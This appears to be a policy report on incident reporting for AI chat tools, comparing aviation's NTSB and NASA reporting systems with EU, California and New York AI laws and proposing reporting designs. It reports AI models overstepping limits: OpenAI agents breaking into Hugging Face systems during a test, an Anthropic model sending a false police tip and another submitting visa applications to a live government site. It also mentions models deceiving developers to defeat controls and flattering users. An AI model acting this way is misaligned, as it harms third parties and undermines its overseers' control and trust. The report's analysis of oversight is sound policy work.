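In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. The board investigates, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its official reports as evidence in damages cases. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to take part because the board has no regulatory power, is insulated from politics, and gives participants access to information about the incident.

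Near misses go through a separate, voluntary channel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works in four steps:

- A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
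- NASA's analysts read it and may telephone the reporter with questions.
- They remove identifying details and send back the part of the form that carries the reporter's name.
- They add the anonymous report to a database, and alert the FAA or others who can fix the hazard.

Reporters get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and have had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

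The immunity gives pilots a personal reason to report, and they have reason to trust the promise because NASA is independent. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. Confidentiality alone may not be enough, because some people fear exposure even when a system is anonymous.

Aviation also collects reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most of these reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed.

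### Does reporting make people safer?

ASRS has received more than 2 million reports, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that it has revealed hazards unknown from other sources. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions, but weaker evidence that ASRS has prevented crashes, because flying became safer for several reasons at once. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

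For a more direct measurement, Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 study of laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practices. That is a benefit of accountability, but it is little evidence that companies learn from one another's near misses.

The aviation model has also failed in the railway industry, despite NASA's involvement. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

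Differences between AI companies and airlines make the aviation model harder still to copy. Immunity from licence suspension is valuable to pilots, but engineers at AI companies have no such licence and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes but hardly exist in AI. Competition also discourages AI companies from revealing how they train their models, which other companies may need to know to learn from a failure. A close relationship between the FAA and airlines has helped reporting, but Wei and Heim warn that the same relationship in AI could let companies capture their regulator.

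### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

The table gives the main reporting duties that could apply to a chat tool.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What becomes public | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Nothing routinely | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules, for many systems to December 2027 |
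| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Under the code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Nothing routinely | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
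| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | An annual report from a state office | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None; operators send routine figures | Once a year, from 1 July 2027 | The state posts the figures online | 1 January 2026 |

Most chat tools fall outside Article 73 because the Act does not class them as high-risk. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, so a recruitment chatbot could qualify. The Act's monitoring rules also require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

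Article 55, which is more relevant to general assistants, requires developers of the largest models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The general-purpose AI code sets deadlines for these reports and explicitly includes serious harm to mental health. A developer must report if it has good reason to suspect that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

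SB 53 has a much narrower trigger. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- the theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

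Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed.

Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that California's decisions matter elsewhere. New York originally planned to tie reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's definition. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law covering incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

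SB 243 is the only law in the table written for chat tools. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Each year they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals but does not require incident reports.

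The number of referrals is a poor warning sign, because it counts the times a safeguard worked. Suppose the invented service refers 90% of suicidal users to a crisis line one year and 60% the next. If the number of suicidal users stays the same, the published count falls by a third. A reader might conclude that fewer users were in distress, when in fact the tool was failing more of them. The state could avoid this by also asking for an estimate of how many users needed a referral.

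### Chatbot harms that nobody has to report

The table covers a case where the invented service's provider operates in the EU, California and New York and trains a model large enough to fall under all the frontier rules. It shows how the rules would probably apply to the events an early-warning system is meant to detect.

| Event | EU rules for large models | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
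| A user dies by suicide after the tool encouraged it | Report within 10 days | No report | No report of the death |
| A user follows the tool's advice on doses and becomes seriously ill | Report within 15 days | No report | No report |
| A pharmacist catches the wrong dose in time | No report | No report | No report |
| Users see less of their friends as they grow dependent on the tool | No report unless someone's health is seriously harmed | No report | No report |
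| A new version flatters users more often | No report | No report | No report |
| Users accept twice as many wrong answers as before | No report | No report | No report |
| People with certain names get worse answers about loans | Report only if this infringes a law protecting fundamental rights | No report | No report |

None of the rules covers the pharmacist's near miss, the rise in flattery or the growth in misplaced trust, although these events would give the earliest warning. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If chat tools were similar, a rule limited to major harm would exclude more than 99% of incidents.

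The gap is wider for small providers. Suppose a companion app with 50,000 users runs on a model that the app's maker downloaded. The app's maker is not normally a frontier developer. The model's developer has to report an incident only if it learns of it, and it cannot see the app's conversations, so even a suicide might go unreported.

Most deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police criticised the delay of about two months. Anthropic might still have met a 15-day deadline that started on discovery, because most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. Deadlines are therefore of limited use unless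 companies must also look for incidents. Regulators could ask for the dates of the event, its discovery and the report, and publish the average gaps between them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test with inadequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

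SB 53's definition helps explain why the law did not cover the breach, since an agent can break into another company without killing or injuring anyone, causing a catastrophe or deceiving its own developer. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, which California's governor vetoed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener says this gap was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

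After OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident, other developers soon found similar ones that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). This is good evidence for sharing, because the other developers knew what to look for from the disclosure. They might have learned nothing if the two companies had kept quiet, as California's law would have allowed.

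### Proposals for a better system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven decisions that anyone designing a reporting system must make. The last two columns of the table show how these decisions could apply to a possible pair of systems for chat tools, modelled on those in aviation.

| Decision | Options | For serious harm | For near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
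| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Providers, to a regulator | Employees and providers, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm | Hazards and near misses |
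| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open | Confidential |
| What follows | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Audit and regulatory action | Information sharing |

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite choices. An engineer who could trigger a fine by admitting a mistake will probably stay silent, but a family whose child has died needs an authority that can demand answers.

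Adverse-event reporting, the approach used for medicines, would also take reports from the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends it partly because existing regulators could act on many reports without new powers over AI. Reports of bad loan advice could go to a financial regulator, for example, and reports of wrong doses to a health agency. Georgetown University's CSET proposed in 2024 to combine compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports in one system run by an independent body. It had found only two organisations that actively collected reports of AI incidents from the public.

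GovAI, a think tank, wants compulsory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigation of the most serious cases, because neither the EU nor California currently guarantees it. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that they carry out their plans to fix the fault.

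The disagreement about near misses is partly about who has the information. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, which suits mistakes that an engineer knows about but that left no trace. A provider that measures its failure rates every month has little need to wait for a voluntary report. A regulator could require it to report any confirmed doubling in the rate of dangerous answers, while engineers could report unrecorded mistakes through a confidential system. Neither kind of report should lead to punishment if nobody was harmed.

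Matias and Zhang are more concerned about models that anyone can download. The developers of these models cannot observe most incidents, so Matias and Zhang propose that everyone in the supply chain report them, including the companies that build products on the models. They also argue that the computing power used in training, which the frontier laws rely on, is a poor guide to risk. A better rule would depend on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate. For a companion app, the age and vulnerability of its users would also matter.

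A European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite supports their point about the supply chain. In the poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If chat users behave similarly, a companion app's maker will hear about most problems before the model's developer does. A law could require the app's maker to pass serious complaints on.

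### The US government's plans of October 2026

The US government began to build a reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

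The next day, three federal agencies published guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes actions directed by an outside attacker. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. In the guidance, the agencies provide channels for reporting both and ask companies to preserve evidence and investigate root causes.

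This is the closest the United States has come to an official near-miss system for AI, but it would do little for people who use chat tools. A tool that flatters a deluded user has not breached any control, so the event would not count. Participation is also voluntary, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

Congress may go further. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate cyberattacks that involve AI, with a role similar to the NTSB's (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The task force has also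 given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These audits could help chat users if they cover flattery and dependence as well as hacking.

### Too many reports

A broad duty to report near misses could overwhelm whoever receives the reports. After the invented service's faulty update, the tool urges users to stop a prescribed medicine in 15,000 conversations a week. If the provider filed a report for each of these conversations, this one fault would produce 780,000 reports in a year, almost 20 times the yearly average at ASRS. The provider should instead file one report on the fault, with the number of conversations affected, the failure rate before and after the update, and a few examples with personal details removed.

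Raising the reporting threshold reduces the number of reports, but makes it easier for companies to avoid filing them. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same defect. Exemptions can have the same effect. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

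For chat tools, a list of specific triggers would leave less room for argument than a phrase such as "serious risk", which has some of the design faults already found in escalation rules. The provider could report each confirmed case from its list of grave events and each confirmed doubling of a tracked failure rate. Wei and Heim also suggest phased reports. A provider would send a short notice soon after discovery and add the cause and remedy after investigating, so it would not have to choose between a fast report and an accurate one.

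### Legal exposure

A useful report describes what failed, when staff knew and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that the same information could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. SB 243 adds to the legal risk by letting people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write down as little as possible.

A safe harbour reduces this risk by protecting companies that report in good faith from certain legal consequences. GovAI recommends testing the idea. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines it with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In the United States, the White House task force has urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity problems in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media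 Monitor* (2026). That proposal covers companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks, so a provider whose tool gave dangerous advice could not rely on it.

A safe harbour that is too wide would protect companies from claims by the people they have harmed. If reporting a suicide prevented the family from suing, the provider would have a strong incentive to report it but much less reason to fix the tool. The aviation rules are a better model because they keep the NTSB's conclusions out of damages cases but still let lawyers obtain records and question witnesses. A similar law for chat tools would keep a provider's incident report out of court but still let the family demand the conversations, test results and internal messages.

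Incident reports should also protect the people who use chat tools, because a conversation included in a report could reveal someone's illness or sexuality to a government agency. A fault can usually be described without names, so the provider should leave them out and send a whole conversation only when investigators cannot understand the fault without it. Police referrals should go through a separate channel.

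### The burden on small companies

If each full report takes 20 hours and a company files ten a year, reporting would take about 2% of all working time at a business with five employees, which may also need a lawyer. At a company with thousands of employees, the share would be tiny. Strict reporting rules could therefore help large providers by driving out small competitors.

A lighter reporting duty makes more sense for small companies than an exemption, because an exemption would leave out many companion apps, whose users may be at greater risk than those of a general assistant. A small provider could fill in a one-page form when a user suffers serious harm, and send complaints about the model to its developer, which has the staff to investigate. Matias and Zhang also want reporting to be less burdensome, partly because the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid it.

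A single place to report incidents would also help. A company with users in California, New York and Europe may have to describe one incident on several forms with different deadlines. For oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes one report and forwards it to the responsible agencies. A national centre for AI incidents could do the same. It could also remove names from the report and warn every other company that uses the faulty model.
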